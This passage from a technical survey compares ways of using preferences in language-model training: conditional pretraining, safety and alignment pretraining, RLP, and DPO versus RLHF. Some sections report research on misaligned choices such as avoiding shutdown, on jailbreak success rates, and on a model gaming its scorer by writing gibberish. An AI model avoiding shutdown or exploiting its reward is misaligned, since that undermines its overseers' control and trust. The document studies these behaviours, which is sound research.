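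The two signals can also be applied together. When Bansal and colleagues averaged the SFT and reinforcement learning updates within each training step, they got a higher pass@32 than with any other recipe that used one worked solution per problem, including the usual sequence of SFT and then reinforcement learning.

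## Using preferences during pretraining

Developers usually train a model to imitate all of its training text, including insults and leaked phone numbers, and then train it not to write the parts they dislike. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) instead used preferences from the first training step, because they argued that large models resist forgetting what they have learned. They didn't want to delete the bad text, since a model also learns useful things from it, so they scored the training text automatically and changed the loss to take account of the scores.

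Preferences can guide pretraining even though a random policy almost never writes anything worth rewarding. The model learns from existing text that has been scored, and nearly every objective tested still gives it a target at each token.

### Five objectives applied to one document

Let a document $x$ have $n$ segments $x^1, \dots, x^n$, which are sentences in prose and lines in code. A reward function $R$ scores each segment, with higher scores for better text. Korbak and colleagues compared ordinary imitation with five objectives, written here as losses to minimize.

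Filtering drops every document whose average score does not exceed a threshold $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{filter}}(x) = \begin{cases} -\log \pi_\theta(x) & \text{if } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} R(x^i) > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model makes several passes over the remaining documents, so it still trains on the same number of tokens.

Conditional training keeps every document but puts a marker $c^i$ in front of each segment. The marker means "good" if the segment's score reaches the threshold and "bad" if it does not. The loss is ordinary imitation of the marked text:

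$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}}(x) = -\log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^n, x^n)$$

To generate text, the software starts with the "good" marker and blocks the "bad" one.

Unlikelihood training imitates the good segments and lowers the probability of each token in the bad ones. Writing $x^i_j$ for token $j$ of segment $i$ and $h^i_j$ for all the text before it, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}(x) = -\sum_{i:\,R(x^i) > t}\ \sum_j \log \pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid h^i_j) \; - \; \alpha \sum_{i:\,R(x^i) \le t}\ \sum_j \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid h^i_j)\big)$$

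Reward-weighted regression (RWR) has no threshold. It multiplies each segment's imitation loss by a weight that grows exponentially with the score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RWR}}(x) = -\sum_{i} e^{R(x^i)/\beta} \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) also trains a value function $V$, which predicts the segment's score at each token. The weight then depends on how far the actual score exceeds the prediction:

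$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AWR}}(x) = -\alpha \sum_{i,j} e^{(R(x^i) - V(x^i_j))/\beta} \log \pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid h^i_j) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{i,j}\big(V(x^i_j) - R(x^i)\big)^2$$

Take the document "The museum is free. Only idiots pay." Counting the full stops, the sentences have five and four tokens. Suppose the model currently gives every token a probability of 0.2, and a toxicity classifier gives the sentences probabilities of 0 and 0.9 of being toxic, so their rewards are 0 and −0.9. With $\beta = 1$, $\alpha = 1$ for unlikelihood and $\alpha = 0.5$ for AWR (the settings in the toxicity experiments), and an invented value estimate of −0.2 throughout, the losses are:

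| Objective | "The museum is free." | "Only idiots pay." | Effect on the second sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 8.05 | 6.44 | More probable |
| Filtering | 0 | 0 | None |
| Conditional training | 8.05, plus the marker | 6.44, plus the marker | More probable after "bad" |
| Unlikelihood | 8.05 | 0.89 | Less probable |
| RWR | 8.05 | 2.62 | More probable, at 0.41 of the usual strength |
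| AWR | 4.91, plus 0.10 for $V$ | 1.60, plus 0.98 for $V$ | More probable, at 0.41 of the first sentence's strength |

Filtering removes the harmless sentence along with the insult. Unlikelihood training keeps the harmless sentence, but it lowers the probability of "Only", "pay" and the full stop as well as "idiots", because the score is for the whole sentence and doesn't show which word is offensive.

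RWR's weakness is that it still trains the model to imitate toxic text, only less strongly. It weights each sentence by $e^{R/\beta}$, the same factor that appears in the optimum of reward maximization with a KL penalty, with the training text in place of the reference policy. A toxicity probability cannot exceed 1, so the reward cannot fall below $-1$, and at $\beta = 1$ even the most toxic sentence possible keeps a weight of $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. AWR has the same problem wherever its value estimates are similar.

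Conditional training also imitates the insult, but in a context that the software later avoids. If training were perfect, the probability of a segment after the "good" marker would be

$$\pi(x^i \mid \text{good}) = \begin{cases} p(x^i) / P(\text{good}) & \text{if } R(x^i) \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the training text (leaving out the earlier segments for simplicity). This is Bayes' rule again, with evidence that either rules a segment out or leaves it in. The method therefore selects the better part of the training text, while the model still learns from the rest. It has no incentive to write anything better than that part.

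### The 2023 results

Korbak and colleagues trained models for three tasks, each model with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion tokens of training data. For toxicity, the Detoxify classifier scored each sentence. For personal information, a detector counted names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar items per character. For Python code, a style checker counted violations of PEP 8, the standard style guide. A sentence needed a toxicity probability below about 0.0006 to be marked "good", and in the other two tasks a single detected item or style violation made a segment "bad".

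They then drew 4,096 samples from each model and scored them with the same tools. The mean toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary imitation and 0.0011 after conditional training, which is 92% lower. The score for conditional training was still falling when training ended.

Conditional training was also the only method that no other method beat on both undesirable content and general ability in any of the three tasks. The researchers measured ability mainly by KL divergence from GPT-3, or from OpenAI's Codex model for code. This measure favours models trained like GPT-3, so benchmarks are a useful check. On GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, the conditional models scored 71.4 in the toxicity experiment and 72.5 in the personal-information experiment, while the imitation models scored 72.1 in both. The conditional models were slightly better at predicting the last word of a passage.

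HumanEval, which tests whether generated programs work, was the exception. Every feedback method lowered the scores, perhaps partly because a marker for neat code doesn't indicate whether the code is correct. Only filtering caught up with imitation when the model had 100 tries per problem. Filtering also produced the fewest style violations.

RWR and AWR reduced undesirable content only slightly and seemed to make the models much less capable. Some of that loss may come from the training settings. In the toxicity experiment, both methods used batches 16 times as large as the other methods did, and so made a sixteenth as many updates. They scored 58.2 and 66.0 on GLUE in that experiment, compared with 70.1 and 72.7 in the personal-information experiment, where every method used the same batch size.

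The researchers also had InstructGPT search for prompts that would provoke bad outputs. After ten rounds, the conditional models were still up to ten times better than the imitation models on toxicity and personal information, but their outputs got worse with each round. Unlikelihood training was the most robust method on toxicity and the least robust on personal information.

### Early feedback against late feedback

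Korbak and colleagues tested the usual order, imitation first and then feedback, by taking imitation models that were halfway or nine-tenths of the way through pretraining and using feedback for the rest. On personal information, conditional training from the start scored 0.0013. Switching to feedback halfway through, for the last 1.6 billion tokens, scored 0.0018, and switching nine-tenths of the way through scored 0.0023.

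The paper's text gives the length of that shortest stage as 3.3 billion tokens, which must be a mistake for about 330 million, because 3.3 billion is the entire training budget. The setup describes 300 million tokens of feedback after 2.97 billion of imitation, and the figure captions give 330 million. The researchers also call early feedback two to three times as effective as the short stage, but 0.0023 is only 1.8 times 0.0013.

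The comparison varies both the timing and the amount of feedback. The early model had feedback on every token and the late ones on a half or a tenth of them, so the result might simply mean that more feedback is better. The short stage was also at a disadvantage because adding the two new markers to a pretrained model made it temporarily worse, and it took about 100 million tokens, a third of the stage, to recover. On the other hand, even a tenth of the training budget is well above the 0.1% to 1.6% used in the fine-tuning runs that Korbak and colleagues cite for comparison.

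More importantly, the experiment compared early and late use of the same supervised objectives, not early feedback with RLHF. Korbak and colleagues also tried fine-tuning by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left it out because they could not make it competitive with supervised fine-tuning.

The experiment also used automatic scorers instead of human ratings, and the same scorers rated both the training text and the results. A model that exploited a scorer's mistakes would have looked like a success. The models had only about a tenth as many parameters as the smallest InstructGPT model. They completed text and did not follow instructions, so the experiment did not measure helpfulness.

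### Labels and selected text in larger models

Conditional training has since worked at a larger scale. Korbak and colleagues note that Google put similar markers in a fraction of the pretraining data for its PaLM 2 model, with good results on toxicity. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used conditional training to improve ability instead. An AI judge rated documents on qualities such as expertise and accuracy, and the researchers put the rating, from "low" to "high", in front of the text. In a 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, with ratings only on the mathematics and code, the average benchmark score rose from 43.1 to 48.7, and the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, rose from 32.8 to 37.7. So markers need not harm programming, at least when they reflect how useful the code is and not only its style.

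Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined labels with rewritten text in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web pages for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite harmful ones with an explanation of the risks. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and into short moral lessons. They also inserted a warning tag at random positions in harmful text. During generation, they looked one token ahead and discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to produce the tag. Before any post-training, harmful prompts succeeded 44% of the time against an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model and 11% against the safety-pretrained one.

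Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that the best time to start these measures depended on the decoding method. They started them at the beginning of a 600-billion-token run, after 20%, after 60% or never. Each model saw only safe text until the measures began. With ordinary sampling, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one that saw only safe text throughout was the least safe. With the decoding method that avoids the warning tag, starting at the beginning worked best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. The models that started later also saw less of the special safety data, but safety did not rise steadily with the amount.

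Alignment pretraining keeps the ordinary imitation loss and expresses preferences only through the choice of text, without markers or scores. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models learn how an AI behaves from reading about AI. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and added about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice.

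The researchers tested each model on questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown. The ordinary base model picked the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered this rate to 31%, and adding the documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%. Documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51%. The synthetic documents described scenarios similar to those in the questions, so some of the improvement could come from that similarity. But the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on separate questions for which the researchers wrote no documents.

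### Rewards from a post-trained model

A model trained on labelled or selected documents still learns by imitating text. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) had a model at Meta write its own continuations during pretraining and used a post-trained model to judge them. Their method splits each document into chunks of 128 tokens. The candidates for each chunk can include the original text, a safer rewrite and up to 16 continuations written by the model in training. The judge scores the candidates, and an online version of DPO trains the model to prefer the best one over the worst. A simpler variant trains the model to imitate the best candidate.

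Most of the experiments continued training an already pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter model. Optimizing for safety raised its average safety score from 76.9 to 91.1, and a separate run for factuality raised its factuality score from 42.3 to 57.6. The same AI model judged factuality in both training and evaluation, which may have contributed to that gain. Training for one goal did not also achieve the other, so the reward has to include everything the developers want.

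The runs from scratch are more relevant to the usual order of imitation first and preferences second. Early in those runs, the judge mostly chose the original or rewritten text over the model's own attempts, but it chose the attempts more often as the model improved. Imitation therefore still came first, though within a single stage. Imitation also produced most of the safety gain. Imitating the rewrites alone raised the safety score from 85.2 to 96.7, while having the judge choose between rewrites and the model's own attempts raised it only to 97.5. The judge mainly improved quality. With the judge, the model's outputs beat those of the original pretrained model 32.4% of the time, compared with 1.6% after imitating rewrites alone.

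The reward has to include quality, as a run without a judge showed. The model trained on its own outputs and scored 99.5 for safety because it wrote meaningless strings of words and symbols.

### Rewards for predicting ordinary text

Some recent methods with "reinforcement" and "pretraining" in their names use no human preferences. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model writes out reasoning before predicting the next token of an ordinary document, and receives a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the text. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) extends the prediction target from the next token to the next segment.

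Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replaced the pass/fail reward with a graded one. The model writes a thought $c_t$ before token $x_t$, and the reward is the increase in the log-probability of the real token:

$$r(c_t) = \log \frac{p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c_t)}{\bar p_\phi(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

Here $\bar p_\phi$, a slowly updated average of the model's recent versions, predicts the token without a thought. If a thought raises the probability of "Paris" after "The capital is" from 0.2 to 0.8, its reward is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is about −0.69. The algorithm samples 16 thoughts at a position, compares each thought's reward with the average of all 16, and updates only the probabilities of the thoughts' tokens.

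Averaged over the data distribution $p^*$, the reward is a difference between two imitation losses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_t \sim p^*}[r(c_t)] = \mathrm{CE}\big(p^*, \bar p_\phi(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big) - \mathrm{CE}\big(p^*, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t}, c_t)\big)$$

CE stands for cross-entropy. RLP therefore uses reinforcement learning to pursue the imitation objective. If the next word in a document is an insult, a thought that helps predict the insult receives a positive reward.

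RLP also supplements ordinary pretraining rather than replacing it. Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied it to models that had finished, or nearly finished, pretraining, and rewarded only one token per document. On a fixed set of reasoning data, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored an average of 43.4 after RLP and 38.0 after further imitation training with the same amount of computation, though the imitation run used 35 times as much text.

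### Which gains survive post-training

Most of these gains are still there after post-training, but several become much smaller. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the comparison model and the second for the model with the early intervention:

| Study and measure | Before post-training | After the same post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tice and colleagues: misaligned choices | 45% and 9% | 34% and 9% |
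| Maini and colleagues: successful attacks | 44% and 11% | Near 0% for both |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues, 1.7 billion parameters: average score | 30.9 and 36.0 | 39.9 and 42.5 |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues, 12 billion parameters: average score | 42.8 and 61.3 | 65.3 and 68.1 |

After post-training, RLP's lead over the comparison model halves in the small model and shrinks from 18.5 points to 2.8 in the large one, although scores keep rising and Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the gains as compounding. The large comparison model ended up ahead on some science tests with sampled answers. RLP had raised the large model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 54 to 79 with only 250 million tokens of text. That is probably too little text to teach so many facts, so RLP may mostly have taught the model to use knowledge it already had, which post-training also does. The lead from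 Cui and colleagues' quality labels was also smaller after post-training. It was 6.3 points after continued pretraining on a general mix of text, and between 0.8 and 1.7 points after SFT, on a different set of benchmarks.

Tan and colleagues tested whether the benefit lasts through later training, but only for reasoning. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to insert useful thoughts into ordinary text, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The model averaged 38% on reasoning benchmarks, compared with 12% for a model that had the same reinforcement learning without the first stage. A much larger model wrote the example thoughts, so part of the gain comes from imitating a stronger model.

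For safety pretraining, the difference reappeared when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models again on harmless school mathematics. Attacks then succeeded 38.8% of the time against the ordinary model, despite its earlier safety tuning. Pretraining on only the safest text raised the rate to 43.8%. Rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons together lowered it to 20.0%, and adding the warning tags and the special decoding lowered it to about 8%. When the tags were introduced only in instruction tuning, the rate was about 30%. This comparison of early and late tagging is better evidence for an early start than the 2023 comparison because both models had the same kind of label, though the early one again saw far more of it.

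Alignment pretraining also worked when it started late. When Tice and colleagues added the synthetic documents only in the last 1% of base training, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added about ten times as many documents throughout training. The intervention lowered average benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points. Oddly, the model trained on extra stories of misbehaving AIs was also better aligned than the ordinary model after post-training. This may be because bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has already been trained on examples of it, which would also fit the poor results from using only safe text.

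The strongest evidence against durability comes from Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. During midtraining, a late stage of pretraining, they trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about a fictional shipping dispatcher who follows a charter of rules, even when a cheaper crew is available. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when 2% of the fine-tuning examples (164) favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

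All the fine-tuning examples that distinguished between the two motives pointed towards profit, and the other 98% fitted both. This makes the reversal less extreme than it looks for a model that had read 190 million tokens about the charter. The post-training in Tice and colleagues' experiment had no such examples contradicting the earlier documents. Early training may therefore decide what post-training leaves open, but be overridden when post-training contradicts it.

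The effect also depends on the type of post-training. In a 26-billion-parameter model, reading about the charter raised the rate of charter-following choices by 34 points after SFT on the ambiguous decisions, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same decisions without written reasoning. When the model reasoned first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still picked the cheaper crew. Tice and colleagues used only SFT and DPO, so their result doesn't show whether the effects of alignment pretraining would last through the long reinforcement learning runs now used to train reasoning models.

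## Whether preference training is another route to maximum likelihood

Imitation is maximum likelihood training on text, and fitting a reward model is maximum likelihood training on comparisons. It isn't obvious why a reinforcement learning stage should come next. A reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons contains no information about people's preferences beyond those comparisons, and the policy's own samples contain no human judgements. If developers only want to fit the data, they could fit the policy to the comparisons directly.

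### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the optimum of reward maximization with a KL penalty, where the best policy is the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by a normalizer $Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

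Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it is a sum over all possible responses. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss, with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_w) - \hat r(x, y_l)\big)$$

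Here $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ is the policy's implicit reward. In the earlier example with two answers, the reference probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, the rewards were 0 and 1, and the optimal probabilities at $\beta = 0.5$ were 0.549 and 0.451. The implicit rewards are then $0.5 \ln(0.549/0.9) = -0.247$ and $0.5 \ln(0.451/0.1) = 0.753$. Each is 0.247 lower than the original reward, so the difference between them is still 1.

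Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function equals the implicit reward of some policy plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. That amount affects neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy, so writing the reward this way does not limit which preferences or optimal policies it can represent.

For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_l) - \hat r(x, y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

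A training step therefore imitates the preferred response and pushes the model away from the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong ordering. It starts at 0.5, when the policy equals the reference, and falls to 0.12 once the preferred response's implicit reward is 2 points higher. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, a version without this factor could cause the model to degenerate. The loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall even while the preferred response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor.

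### Offline and online training

DPO in this form is offline, because the pairs exist before training starts and the policy never has to generate anything. The InstructGPT procedure is online, because the policy trains on responses it has just generated. The loss does not determine whether training is online or offline. In online DPO, for example, the policy generates the responses, a reward model or judge picks the better and the worse one, and the policy trains on that pair with the DPO loss.

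In the first experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, offline DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and single-turn dialogue. In most later comparisons, PPO did better. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reviews this work and describes much stronger results when developers collect new preference pairs from the updated model at each round than when they use one fixed set.

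### When both routes reach the same policy

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning should work better than training directly on the preference data. They first proved that it can't work better in an idealized setting.

They distinguish two kinds of reward model. A global one reads the whole response and outputs a number, as in InstructGPT. A local one has to be a sum of a policy's log-probabilities over the tokens, $r_\pi(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$. Leave out the reference policy for now, and let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of available reward models and $\Pi$ the set of available policies. The offline route picks

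$$\hat\pi_{\text{MLE}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i} \log \sigma\big(\log \pi(y_w^i \mid x^i) - \log \pi(y_l^i \mid x^i)\big)$$

The online route fits $\hat r \in \mathcal{R}$ with the same loss, then finds the policy with the best sum of expected reward and entropy $H(\pi)$, a measure of how spread out its responses are. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains exactly the functions $\log \pi$ for $\pi \in \Pi$, then

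$$\hat\pi_{\text{RLHF}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat r(x,y)] + H(\pi) = \hat\pi_{\text{MLE}}$$

In the proof, both routes maximize the same expression over the same functions, so the best reward model is $\hat r = \log \hat\pi_{\text{MLE}}$. With an entropy bonus, the optimal policy for a reward $r$ is proportional to $e^r$. Here $e^{\hat r}$ is $\hat\pi_{\text{MLE}}$, which sums to 1, so reinforcement learning returns the policy that the offline route finds directly. With the reference policy restored, a second theorem shows that RLHF gives the same policy as DPO.

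Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which turns demonstrations into preference pairs. The human-written response counts as preferred, and a fresh sample from the model counts as rejected. If the loss is a linear function of the gap instead of a logistic one, its expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}\big[-\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big]$$

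The first term is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The second is zero, because it equals the gradient of $\sum_{y'} \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)$, which is always 1. The model's own samples therefore add noise to the gradient but don't change its average. This theorem holds whatever functions the networks can represent, but it doesn't cover SPIN with its usual logistic loss.

The two theorems about preferences need more:

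- Reward models and policies must cover the same functions. InstructGPT's reward model was far smaller than its largest policy, so the assumption need not hold there.
- Both routes must reach the exact optimum of their objectives.
- The optimum must be unique. If many functions fit the comparisons equally well, the theorems only show that both routes have the same set of best solutions. They don't show that training will find the same one.
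- With a reference policy, the best of all conceivable policies must be one that the network can represent.

The argument about information applies only to a reward model trained once on a fixed dataset. If people label the policy's new responses, or automated tests check them, online training collects new information.

### Online training still wins

Swamy and colleagues then designed an experiment to match the theorems as closely as they could. They trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. The policies and the reward models started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same roughly 93,000 human comparisons. A reward model differed from a policy only in its last layer, and both routes used the DPO loss, so the optimizer couldn't explain a difference in results.

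For the online route, the policy generated 25 summaries per post. The reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked formed a new preference pair. GPT-4o compared the trained models' summaries with reference summaries on 600 posts. The researchers repeated the training with three random seeds.

Online training clearly outperformed offline training. In a related test on different fractions of the data, its win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher. Starting from the SFT model, both methods took the same number of gradient steps, so longer training doesn't explain the difference. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human data. That policy also scored better on the researchers' own training objective, which makes it less likely that online training merely exploited biases in GPT-4o's judgments.

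The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Swamy and colleagues describe the training data as the only difference, but the online runs also multiplied the model's raw scores by 10 before computing probabilities, to match a low sampling temperature. The runs that started from the offline DPO policy used that policy as their new reference, so they could move further from the SFT model. The "online" data was also one large batch sampled from the starting policy, rather than new responses generated as the policy changed.

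### The rival explanations

One common explanation is that feedback on a model's own responses is more useful than feedback on someone else's. Swamy and colleagues dispute this with a theoretical argument. The reward model that labels the new responses was trained on the old comparisons, so its labels add no information, and in principle one could compute the optimal policy from the reward model without sampling. Feedback on the model's own responses may still help in practice, since no one can carry out that computation for a real language model.

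Perhaps the extra samples only make the optimization easier, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier even when the original squares determine the answer. To test this, the researchers also generated and labelled summaries for the posts in the SFT dataset, which they say nearly tripled the training set. Going by the dataset sizes they list, 93,000 and 117,000, the factor was closer to 2.3. The win rate barely improved.

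DPO may also fail to keep the policy close to the reference, because its loss involves only the responses in the dataset. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap. But they point to earlier experiments in which adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO didn't fully close it, and to SimPO, an offline method that does well without a reference policy.

Another possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data, such as the summaries in the human comparisons, which came from many different models. Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote all the summaries and GPT-4o judged which were better. Online training still improved the offline DPO policy, but when it started from the SFT model, it only matched offline DPO. They find this unsurprising, since both methods were now learning from the SFT model's own summaries. But the result also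 suggests that much of online training's original advantage came from training on the model's own responses, an explanation they had dismissed on theoretical grounds.

Reward models do generalize better to unfamiliar responses, which is the last rival explanation, but the difference also appears on familiar data. On held-out comparisons of the same kind as the training data, global reward models were the most accurate, followed by local ones and then DPO's implicit rewards. The same order emerged as $N$ grew when each model picked the best of $N$ summaries. So forcing a reward into a token-by-token sum makes it worse even on familiar data, which needs a separate explanation.

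### When judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues attribute the online advantage to the generation-verification gap, meaning that a good response can be easier to recognize than to produce. They illustrate this with a maze. A few examples can teach that a route should reach the exit without passing through walls, which is enough to judge one. Walking the maze is harder because it requires knowing the right direction at every junction.

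Learning a policy is harder than learning a reward function because the policy's next-token probabilities must account for every way the response could continue. Computing a policy's implicit reward takes only a logarithm, but finding the best policy for a reward takes planning or reinforcement learning. A reward function can therefore be much simpler than its policy, even when the two sets of functions match one to one.

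Neural networks tend to find simple functions that fit their data, so on this account, reward-model training finds a simple reward, and reinforcement learning then finds the policy that is optimal for it. This two-step process searches only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas offline training searches all policies. The researchers prove, under further assumptions, that offline training would give the same result if it searched the same restricted set. They know of no convenient way to enforce that restriction without first training a reward model.

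This would also explain why a reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of the same size in the best-of-$N$ tests. A much larger reward model brought no clear benefit.

The more demanding tests removed the gap in difficulty between judging and writing, to see whether the online advantage would also disappear. In one, the models wrote two-word summaries of at most five tokens. Choosing such a short response requires almost no planning, so judging and writing should be about equally hard. On 6,000 posts, online training improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point.

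In the other case, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much a summary overlaps with a particular human-written one. A perfect judge would need the human summary for each post, and a model with that summary could copy it out. Online training did not improve the score, though another pass of offline training raised it slightly.

Both results fit the theory, but they also have simpler explanations. Two-word summaries leave little room for one model to be better than another. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model wasn't given the human summary of a new post, so it had no good way to predict the score. An inaccurate reward model would fail to help under almost any theory.

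With unlimited comparisons, the online advantage should disappear, because the data would fully determine the right policy. Swamy and colleagues found a roughly constant advantage at every dataset size they tried. They conclude that summarization needs far more comparisons than they had, which is possible but leaves this prediction untested. The theory also predicts a larger advantage on tasks that need longer planning, such as multi-turn conversations and work by agents. The experiments can't settle that, because they covered only one summarization task and models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They also didn't measure how complex the reward or the policy was.

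### Replies from theory and experiment

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute one part of the account, the claim that implicit rewards are less accurate because the model must learn to write good responses as well as judge them. If that were the reason, a model that can't write good responses should judge them badly. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes that visit every point of a network exactly once. These are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. The implicit reward model didn't generate a single correct route, but it picked the correct one in 99.3% of test pairs, against 98.0% for an explicit reward model with its own output layer.

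They also prove that this is possible in general. An implicit reward can score every correct response at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one while the total probability of correct responses grows by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy produces a correct answer once in a trillion tries, the trained policy can rank answers perfectly and still produce a correct one only once in 45 million tries.

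Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference between explicit and implicit reward models to how much each depends on a response's exact wording. An explicit reward model applies its last layer to an internal representation of the whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward depends on the particular tokens. For example, making "Paris" more probable after "The capital is" takes probability away from "the", which could begin the equally correct "the city of Paris".

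They tested this with four ways of agreeing with a statement and four ways of disagreeing, where agreement was always the preferred response. Both kinds of model learned the eight responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right 100% of the time and the implicit ones about 2%. That is far worse than guessing, so training had pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction. Tests on ordinary datasets, with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, gave a more mixed picture:

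| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar problems | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

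After training on chat, the implicit models led by 10 points on mathematics and code, which doesn't fit a general rule that policies learn preferences less well. The results also offer another explanation for the lower accuracy of local reward models in Swamy and colleagues' experiment. Their main claim is about the quality of the final policy, so results about reward model accuracy don't refute it. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the generation-verification gap may still explain why policies trained with RLHF beat those trained with DPO.

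Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop the assumption that the networks can represent the right answer. Even with unlimited data and perfect optimization, the winner then depends on which network is too limited:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy can represent the optimal policy | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
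| Policy cannot | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

If the policy and reward networks are both too limited but can represent the same functions, RLHF and offline DPO again perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both. A limited model can't be accurate everywhere, and online samples let it fit the responses it generates. This advantage doesn't depend on a generation-verification gap.

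Shi and colleagues tested this pattern on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. RLHF did better than DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, but worse when they instead froze most of the reward model. They suggest that a weak reward model explains one of DPO's early wins over PPO.

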